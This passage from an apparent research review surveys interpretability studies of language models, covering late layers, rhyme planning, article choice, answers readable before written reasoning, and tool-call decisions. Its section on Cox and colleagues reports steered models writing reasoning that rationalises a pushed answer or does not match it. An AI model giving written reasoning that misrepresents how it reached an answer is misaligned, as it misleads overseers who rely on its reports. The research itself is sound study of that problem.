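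The jump may also mark the point where the choice becomes readable as a letter. When the options were labelled A to D, Qwen's accuracy on a set of science questions was 70% after the jump and 72% at the end. When the same options were labelled i to iv, its accuracy was 57% after the jump and 77% at the end. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that middle layers may hold the choice in another form, such as "second", which their method would miss.

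### What the later layers add

Researchers can also test what a layer does by skipping it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had very little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. For the current token, layers in the second half were about as important as earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the probabilities for the current token and doesn't compute partial results for reuse.

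Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar division in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found that it shifted little with harder problems or with training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and they infer that the reasoning models do better because they work over longer text rather than computing more deeply for each token.

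"Refining" can include large changes, though. In the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, on an everyday language task, the layers switched at 69% of the depth from mostly erasing what was in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. Yet the overlap between the top five tokens under the logit lens and the final top five didn't exceed 30% until 97% of the depth. Either the late layers replaced most of the candidates, or the lens couldn't read them any earlier. Hu and colleagues call their lens measures somewhat unstable.

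Other results point to late settling. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026), a single-author study of six open models, reports that tokens settle late in most of them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the answer's probability was close to chance in early layers and often rose sharply near the last ones. Removing the answer's direction from the model's activations changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 variant on one benchmark. The paper doesn't claim that answers settle late in general.

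Information can also be present long before the model uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model represents its user's expertise. A probe predicted expertise best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.32 from surface features of the text and 0.25 by chance. Patching in a different expertise level at layer 8 had an effect of only 0.01 on a late readout. The effect reached 0.86 at layer 36 and passed 0.90 from layer 40, by which point the probe was close to chance. Relying on the probe would therefore place the decision about 30 layers too early. Some of the rise in the patching effect is expected because a change at layer 40 passes through fewer layers before the readout. But late patches also changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none.

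### From Dallas to Austin inside one pass

In the Dallas example, swapping Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so the answer depends on an intermediate step that Haiku never writes down. Lindsey and colleagues also found that suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. So the model uses partly separate routes to work out which state is meant and what kind of answer to give.

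During the California swap, the model answered Sacramento even though Dallas was still in the prompt and the shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin was presumably still active. The route through the state can therefore outweigh the shortcut, but the researchers chose the strength of the swap, so the result doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. They found several routes in almost every prompt they studied, some reinforcing each other and some competing. When the routes differ in length, there may be no single layer at which the model settled on Austin, since the shortcut could already support Austin at a layer where the longer route has only reached Texas.

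*Verbalizable Representations* tested the same kind of swap on more prompts, using a newer lens called the Jacobian lens. For a given word, this lens finds the direction at each layer that makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to say that word now or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Over 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

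*Verbalizable Representations* compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number. The "spider" swap therefore probably doesn't change the answer directly, as it would if the "spider" direction already contained some "8".

In the same paper, Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. On a scale where the last layer is 100, 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed the order. A model that had finished the calculation halfway through the pass wouldn't produce this pattern.

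This is hard to reconcile with the results of Csordás and colleagues, who looked for such chains in Llama models and didn't find them. The models used no more layers for questions with more steps, and in arithmetic the later steps didn't depend on later layers. Both results may be right, because the studies used different models and their methods can detect different things. Csordás and colleagues measured the influence of whole layers and whole token states, whereas the Jacobian lens captures a part of the activity that accounts for at most 10% of the variation. A short chain within that small part might barely show up in their measurements.

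### Can a late layer rationalise?

Some late features lower the probability of the answer the model is about to give. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found one that becomes active just before "Austin". They often see such features and suspect that these regulate the model's confidence. If "Austin" has a probability of 98%, for example, lowering its score by one unit reduces that to about 95%, so the answer stays the same. But Lindsey and colleagues are uncertain exactly what these features do, why they are so common and why they are prominent only in late layers. A similar feature in the rhyming poem lowers the probability of "rabbit" but raises that of the fragments "ra" and "bit", so it seems to favour another way of spelling out the word rather than reduce confidence in it.

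The last layers also seem to deal with the form of the output. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "orange" at a range of layers. In the final few layers, the lens instead showed "edly", the fragment needed to finish "crookedly".

So late layers can revise an answer, strengthen or weaken it, or put it into the right form. "Rationalisation" is the wrong word for this, because rationalising means giving a reason for something already settled, and that takes more than one token of text. The late layers of one pass help produce only one token, which in these experiments is usually the answer or its first piece.

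Two papers come closest to the opposite view, that late layers only carry a finished decision forward. *For What Reason?* (2026) patched activity between sentences that differed in whether "so" or "yet" joined their parts. A LLaMA model's choice between "able" and "unable" flipped around layer 15, and the paper concludes that higher layers mostly transmit or refine the decision. *The Hard Decision Layer* draws much the same conclusion from its own results. Even if both are right, passing on a decision doesn't supply a reason for it. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives deep layers a larger role, in which they carry out complex logical integration and determine the final answer. The arithmetic results from Opus 4.5 fit the survey's account better, while Qwen's results on common-sense questions better fit the view that late layers pass on a decision.

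Late layers probably do little to prepare a later justification. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, the second half of the model had little direct effect on later tokens. If this holds more widely, those layers influence an explanation mainly through the token they help select, which becomes part of the input to every later pass.

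## Do models choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it?

A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write "an" first. It may already have chosen "accountant" and picked the article to fit, or it may have picked an article that often follows such phrases and then a noun to fit the article. The finished text doesn't show which happened. The same question applies to longer stretches, such as a line of verse that ends in a rhyme.

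Early work on this question looked for traces of later words in a model's earlier activity. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues read upcoming tokens from a single hidden state, the residual stream at one token and one layer. Hanna and Ameisen note that they did not call this planning. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine then asked whether models prepare for later tokens by computing information that those tokens will need but that does not help predict the next one. The alternative is that information computed to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones, as a by-product.

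Rhyming verse is a good place to look for evidence that models prepare a later word in advance, because a line's last word usually has little bearing on its first. If the rhyme word is active inside the model before the line starts, it is probably there for later use.

### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise. They thought it would write most of the line without planning the ending and select "rabbit" only at the last step, when features for the rhyme and the meaning both supported it.

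In an attribution graph for "rabbit", important parts of the word's support came from the line break, before the second line had begun. Features at the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sounds "eet", "it" and "et", which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features then contributed to features at the end of the second line that make the model more likely to write "rabbit".

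The researchers then changed these features in the real model, and the probabilities for the last word shifted strongly. In the one-token-at-a-time test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green", a feature from another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppression may have had little effect elsewhere because the candidate features were active only at the line break. But "green" came from outside the poem at every token where they added it, so its lack of effect at other tokens is better evidence that the location matters.

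A model could choose the last word of a line early and still write the rest of the line without regard to it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also traced the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", so the model appears to have written the comparison because it could lead to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which leads to the other candidate word.

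The researchers also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme, and the rest of the line changed to suit the new word. The fit is not always good, as in another poem, where a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

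The 70% is how often Haiku wrote towards a word the researchers supplied. It is less clear how often Haiku chooses a word itself and writes towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder (the stand-in from which they read the features) may have missed them.

### Two conditions for planning

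Hanna and Ameisen turned the pattern in this couplet into a definition. A model that has read n tokens is planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k > 1.
- Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write a context that licenses t, meaning words that t can naturally follow.

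The next token is at position n + 1, so requiring k > 1 excludes ordinary next-token prediction. The backward condition is harder to meet. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be only forward planning, because the word in between would be "is" whatever the capital. The kind of preparation Wu and colleagues asked about can also fail the backward condition, if the model stores information for later without using it to choose the words in between.

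Decoding a later word from a model's activity meets neither condition, since both concern what the representation causes. Hanna and Ameisen showed this with a story task adapted from *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which had equated successful probing with planning. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt then predicted which of four common animals would appear. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer of Llama 3 8B and nearly as high for Qwen3 8B and 32B.

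Next they replaced the activity at that token, at every layer, with activity from a story that had produced a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the other story's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The first sentence of the original story was still in the prompt, so the model could have based the animal on that instead. The wording before the animal didn't point to a particular one either. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" fit many animals.

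### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the simplest cases that could meet both conditions, using sentences in which a short function word has to agree with the word after it. They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as one leading to "an accountant".

All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. This result is not very informative, because "a" is the more common article and the two smallest models wrote it every time. Recall of "an", the share of cases calling for "an" in which the model wrote it, is a better measure. It rose with model size, and only the 14B model exceeded 0.8.

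The smaller models failed even though they could do the task. Hanna and Ameisen also used sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1". Small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number by the time they had to write it, but it had no effect on the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, but the 14B and 32B models often did not, and tended to write 1 after a wrong "is". So in the larger models the expected number shapes the verb, but a verb already written can override the number, much as someone else's argument could override an expected answer in the anachronism tests.

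The researchers looked for planning features that were active at the last word of the prompt, before the article. A feature counted if it directly promoted the expected noun, or if the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. In the 14B model, a feature for accounting activated features that promote writing "an". When a model had chosen the right article, the researchers set its planning features to zero, and when it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied them by five. Setting the features to zero made models worse at writing "an", and multiplying them made models much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". That makes sense if models write "a" by default and need the expected noun only to choose "an".

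Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have the same mechanism in a less reliable form. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer of their planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an". The 14B model had many active in both cases.

A simpler explanation is that "accountant" and "an" have similar directions inside the model. Boosting the noun would then raise the article directly, without a step that selects the article to fit the noun. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, leaving only the direct effects. Zeroing then did less harm, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, probably the ones that promote "a" or "an". In a separate test, they steered ordinary stories towards the planned nouns. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put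 "a" or "an" before it, which also counts against a direct link.

Hanna and Ameisen found planning in "is 1 dog left" as well as in "an accountant". A model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans several tokens, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left". Their argument is convincing for English agreement, but the models plan inconsistently across tasks. When the task was to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", no model's recall of "la" exceeded 0.6. The researchers found few planning features, and changing them made little difference. Results were better in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun after it. In ten sentences, swapping the features for the nouns produced the matching measure word in up to 52% of cases.

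These experiments are the clearest evidence of backward planning in open models, partly because the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences.

### Couplets in the same models

Planning a rhyme means choosing a word further in advance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines written by Qwen3 32B and had each model write a second line. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting matching vowels as rhymes.

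Its circuits looked much more like the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. One couplet ran "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model began the second line with little sign of planning. Partway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then carried the "-ayed" sound forward, and the features for that sound stayed active until the model wrote a rhyming word.

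Interventions supported this account. When the researchers boosted the near-the-end features early in the line, most models rhymed more than two tokens too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, though their lines stayed fluent.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given that they often miss rhymes anyway. The researchers count this as forward planning.

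The backward test used two versions of each second line, one that the model had written normally and one that it had written while being steered towards a new rhyme. The last word was removed from both, and the steered model had to supply it. If the earlier words in the steered line had been chosen to lead to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them than after the original line. It produced the rhyme equally often after both, even though steering had changed the wording, and in the 8B and 14B models had changed it by more than random sampling would.

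A few of the 14B model's couplets hinted at planning for a specific word. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the openings of simple stories. Some outputs adapted to the word, so that a girl "saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of attempts contained the word, made sense and led up to it suitably.

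### Is planning universal, or do models only remember the rhyme?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a far stronger conclusion, calling planning a universal mechanism. They report finding it in all 23 open models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Their steering vector is again a difference between average activations, for example on first lines that rhyme with "light" and first lines that rhyme with "sing", and they add it at a single token. Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In nearly all of them, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

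Steering at the last word of the first line is hard to interpret as evidence of planning, because that is where the model reads "wing". Making the activity there resemble the activity for "light" may have the same effect as replacing the word in the prompt. The model would then rhyme with "light" even if it didn't use the rhyme until the final word of the second line. Steering at this position typically worked best in the lower layers, which is what we would expect if steering changes which word the model has read. Successful steering there shows that information from that position determines the later rhyme, but not that the model has already chosen a rhyming word.

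Maar and colleagues' regeneration test provides better evidence of backward planning. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second, leaving only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and have the model supply a new last word. With the first line gone, any preference for an "-ight" word must come from the remaining words of the second line. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the regenerated word matched that rhyme nearly as often as it matched the original rhyme in ordinary lines.

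Some of this could come from subject matter, since lines that end in "night" tend to be about different things from lines that end in "king". This is less of a problem for the steered lines, because they follow first lines written for another rhyme, but the steering vector may also encode some subject matter. The test also gives full credit to a line in which only the last few words lead up to the rhyme. For example, after "bathed in a golden", the word "golden" is probably the main reason "light" is likely.

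The same paper extends the claim to short factual questions. Steering a model from one answer to another, such as from "elephant" to "whale", also shifted its choice between "an" and "a" in the right direction in all 23 models. This doesn't contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding that their smallest models always wrote "a", because the two papers measured different things. Shifting how often a model uses each article is easier than getting it to use the correct one every time. Maar and colleagues also had no equivalent of the frozen-features control for this task, so their vector may have raised the article's probability directly.

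A useful control tested Gemma 3 27B on a sum about lost keys. Steering the model from the answer 3 towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Writing "is" into the prompt instead never made it answer "1", so steering must have changed the expected number as well as the verb. But this was one favourable example. Over the whole test set, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

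### Rhyme information that most models don't use

Steering at the last word may only change what the model has read, so the line break is a more informative place to test. In the workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. To measure how much rhyme information gathers at the line break, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe at the first token of the second line from the accuracy of a probe at the line break, and reported the largest gap at any layer. In Gemma 3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model had a gap clearly above zero. The average distance from the line break to the rhyme is about eight tokens. On ordinary text, probes for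 a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the information is specific to verse.

A model can hold information about the coming rhyme at the line break without having planned the rhyme. Anyone who knows that the first line ends in "fright" can guess "night" or "light", and Ma and Rui point out that the line break may simply collect this information through attention, without the model using it at any later token.

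They tested this by activation patching between prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" prompt into the model's run on the "fright" prompt. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the copied activations had carried the rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that switched rhyme after patching all layers at one position.

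| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B is the only one of the 14 models that makes real use of the rhyme information at the line break. Probes can be misleading about this, because a probe could read rhyme information at Gemma 3 12B's line break, yet replacing that information changed nothing. In two models, copying in activity from an unrelated sentence at the last word almost never produced the other rhyme, so the effect there came from the copied rhyme itself.

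Ma and Rui also traced the information in the 27B model as it moved from the last word to the line break. Copying one layer at a time, they found that the last word controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. The line break then took over, and its effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, carried most of the transfer. Copying only the part of their output that came from the last word switched the rhyme in 57% of cases. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 48 to 78%. The measure also covers only the final rhyme, so it bears on forward planning but does not show whether the 27B model adapts the words in between.

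### Why the rhyme studies disagree

The studies mostly agree about where the rhyme information takes effect. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break and got a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui didn't test. The difference here depends on the model, but size alone doesn't explain it, since Llama 3.1 70B makes no use of its line break and the smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Haiku also appears to use the line break, but it may well depend on the last word of the first line too. Maar and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activity at that word. In Gemma 3 27B, blocking attention to either the last word or the line break left the model able to rhyme, but blocking both did not.

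Whether planning is universal depends on how it is defined. Maar and colleagues count any earlier representation that encodes properties of a later goal word as forward planning. A rhyming sound represented at the end of the first line qualifies if changing it changes the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen accept the same kind of evidence. Ma and Rui study models that behave this way but describe them as conditioning on the rhyme word throughout. These researchers agree about the observations but disagree about whether remembering what to rhyme with counts as planning.

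Haiku seems to go further and plan for a specific word, because its features represented particular words. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "night" rather than the rhyming word "light", they moved the probabilities by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for a specific word emerges in larger models.

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in Qwen3, but Hanna and Ameisen find very little. The two groups define it in similar terms, so the difference most likely comes from their methods. In Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, the model is given neither the first line nor any steering and only has to beat chance, so even a faint hint of the rhyme in the second line is enough. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, so the model already had the new rhyme. Their test could easily miss a faint hint,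 because the second line's wording had to add to the effect of the steering. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number of them, whereas the average difference that Maar and colleagues use includes everything that distinguishes the two rhymes at that token.

A weak signal about the coming rhyme, near the end of the line, could explain all of these results. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at a few tokens, usually late in the line. In Qwen3 14B's "in the night" example, the effect also covers only a few words. So open models probably often choose the last few words of a line to suit the rhyme. The evidence that a particular word shapes a line from near its beginning comes mainly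 from Haiku, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that experiment.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn and seldom needed. A model has to learn separately how to prepare for a noun and how to prepare for a rhyme. Standard training also penalises a failure to plan only slightly. The model predicts each token of an existing text, so if it fails to predict "an", it is still given "an" and can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so a badly chosen article stays in the text. Such training may therefore encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but in Hanna and Ameisen's tests most of the base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing "an".

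## Is the answer settled before the first word of written reasoning?

In the rhyming couplets, the planned word was about eight tokens ahead. Written reasoning can put hundreds of tokens between a question and its answer. If a model settles the answer before writing any of them, it doesn't need the reasoning to find it. Cox and colleagues looked for such early answers in ordinary instruction-tuned models and found them much more clearly for some kinds of question than for others.

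### Where a probe can already read the answer

The five models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The tasks were to spot anachronisms and to judge whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a short description of, for example, three books on a shelf. The table gives average accuracy across the five models, and the lowest and highest result for every other measure. The last two columns show how many correct answers changed when the reasoning was replaced with dots or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer.

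| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Changed by dots | Changed by opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

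Reasoning barely affected average accuracy on the first two tasks, where the probes were almost perfect. It helped most on logical deduction, where the probes did worst. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while they write.

The link between the gain from reasoning and the probe's AUC is looser than this suggests. Reasoning added just under 10 points on both sport and logical deduction, yet the average AUC was 0.91 for sport and 0.75 for logical deduction. Within logical deduction, the link seems to reverse. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, going from 65% to 90%, and had the most successful probe. Gemma 2 2B had the least successful probe and got only 62% right with or without reasoning. That isn't far above guessing, and no probe can predict guesses well. So a low AUC may mean that the model works out the answer later, or that it never really works it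 out.

A high AUC is also ambiguous, because Cox and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text-only classifier. The two tasks with near-perfect probes are probably the ones where single words reveal the most about the answer. "Clean" in "Keeping things clean" suggests that the action is appropriate, and "iPhone" in a sentence about Iwo Jima suggests an anachronism. In the logic puzzles, true and false statements use much the same words in different arrangements. Gemma 2 9B's 0.878 on those puzzles may therefore be better evidence than its 0.999 on anachronisms that the model works out its answer early.

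The AUC also does not measure how easily a model's answer can be changed. The probes did equally well on social judgements and anachronisms, but reasoning for the opposite answer overturned far more of the answers about anachronisms.

Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Both exceptions were on sport, where 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers changed and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Cox and colleagues treat this as the direct test of whether the answer existed before the reasoning. But on logical deduction, none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers changed, even though its probe at the colon had an AUC of only 0.69. The model could evidently answer without the written reasoning. It may have worked out the answer only when the text after the dots prompted it to, or it may already have encoded the answer at the colon in a form that such a simple probe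 can't detect.

Gemma 2 9B shows the reverse on sport questions. A probe of its early state predicted its answers with a score of 0.956, but half its answers changed when dots replaced the written reasoning. Either the early state predicted the answer without being enough to produce it, or the dots themselves disrupted the model.

### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

In most of the 20 pairings, steering with the probe's vector flipped substantially more answers than steering with orthogonal vectors, which served as the control. Cox and colleagues tested the probe's vector on questions the model had answered correctly, but tested the orthogonal vectors on 50 randomly chosen questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. Wrong answers are probably easier to flip, so this difference should, if anything, have favoured the orthogonal vectors.

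They then examined the reasoning that the models wrote before giving a flipped answer, using GPT-5-mini to check whether each piece contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. They call it *confabulation* when a premise is false but the conclusion follows, *non-entailment* when the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, and *hallucination* when a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow.

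Cox and colleagues' main example of confabulation uses a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and correctly judged the sentence implausible. With the "yes" vector added at a strength of 8, it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and judged the sentence plausible. They argue that a model whose reasoning had merely broken down would not produce a falsehood that supports its answer.

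This is convincing for the Messi case, but such cases are a minority. In a random sample of 200 judged outputs, drawn to check the judge's consistency, the judge labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as hallucination and 5 as sound reasoning. Those last 5 labels must be mistakes, since every answer was wrong. The sample mixes weak and strong pushes, and hallucination became more common as the push grew. Still, more than half of these flips came with reasoning that fits a breakdown at least as well.

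The confabulation label also covers cases quite different from inventing a false career for Messi. One model made a slip when it read that a golfer called Mel had finished above Ada and wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel. Another gave a debatable opinion when it defended telling on people by equating it with whistleblowing.

The argument that steering can change a model's answer without acting through its written reasoning rests mainly on cases of non-entailment, where the answer does not follow from that reasoning. In one example, Gemma 2 2B was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and had to judge whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. When steered towards "no", it wrote that limes are the cheapest but concluded that the statement was implausible.

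The non-entailment category is less clear-cut than this example. When the judge classified the same 200 outputs again, it moved 11 of the 40 non-entailments to hallucination. Cox and colleagues classified only steered outputs, so their results don't show how often these small models write non sequiturs without steering.

A larger problem is that the pushes continued into the final answer. Cox and colleagues concede that the "no" about the limes may come from a push applied while the model was giving that answer.

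These outputs are also limited as evidence of rationalisation because an early decision would have to cause both the reasoning and the answer, and each kind of output shows only one of these effects. In the Messi case, the push shaped the reasoning, but the false premise may then have led to the answer in the ordinary way. In the limes case, the push affected the answer independently of the reasoning, but the reasoning reads as though the model had never leaned towards "no".

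To interpret the probe vectors, Cox and colleagues read each one with the logit lens. The top words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social judgements, along with a lot of junk such as "awtextra". This supports their view that the direction stands for a general concept. However, a concept like "impossible" could be either the model's verdict or an impression that it then reasons from.

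### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied how models decide whether to call a tool, a choice AI assistants make constantly. A *tool* is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model uses by writing a request in a set format. Deciding whether to call one is a choice of action, unlike a yes-or-no question with a right answer that the model can work out. Reasoning models usually deliberate about this choice in writing.

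The experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests, the When2Call benchmark and a set from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Logistic-regression probes read the activity just before the first reasoning token and at eight later points. Before any reasoning, the best probe had an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dropped noticeably about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but was close to 1 by the end.

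Esakkiraja and colleagues think the dip may reflect uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, but it may also come from the measurement. Just before the reasoning, the probe always reads the activity at the same point in the prompt's fixed format. At 5% of the way through, it reads the activity at whatever word each piece of reasoning has reached, and that activity has to help produce the next word. The model can still access the earlier state through attention, so a dip in what the probe can read from one token doesn't mean that the earlier inclination is lost.

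The decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at the end in over 80% of cases. That is well above the roughly 50% expected from two unrelated yes-or-no readings, but in some settings nearly one reading in five may have changed.

### Could the prompt give the decision away?

Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only comparison either, and one would be useful because of how the benchmarks were built. In *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), the requests that call for a tool are unchanged questions written by people. For the other requests, the language model Mixtral 8x22B rewrote such questions so that they lacked a required detail or fell outside what the tool could do. A classifier might therefore tell the groups apart by Mixtral's style. Another 258 of the 3,652 questions come with no tools at all, an even plainer clue. Ross and colleagues also note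 that in the BFCL requests that shouldn't lead to a call, the tools are often largely unrelated to the question.

The probes predicted what the model did, which doesn't always match the benchmark's correct answer, so these clues won't predict every label. The proportions of the labels are also unclear. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe 57% of When2Call as tool calls and 12% as direct answers, whereas Ross and colleagues count 35% as tool calls and none as direct answers.

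Other work shows how much about a model's tool use can be predicted from the prompt alone. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found coding requests where changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", switched Qwen3-8B between calling a tool and replying in text. The part of the prompt that explains the format of a tool call was enough to make calling the default. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found that a separate program given only the request could identify the tool it needed about as accurately as a readout of the model's own activity. Neither paper tested Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes, but much of an AUC of 0.95 on requests like these could easily come from the text. In Mendi and Bent's reasoning model, the early probe's advantage over predictions from the text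 was within the margin of error.

Needing a tool can be mistaken for deciding to call one. A model needs a tool if it would get the task wrong without it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes at the end of the prompt predicted this need with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, even where the models failed to call the tool. Because needing a tool and calling it usually go together, a probe trained to predict the call may be detecting the need instead.

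### "Baby Shark" at full volume

Steering gives better evidence that the state matters. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average difference in that state between calls and non-calls just before the reasoning. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Each flip rate below comes from 100 requests at the strongest setting.

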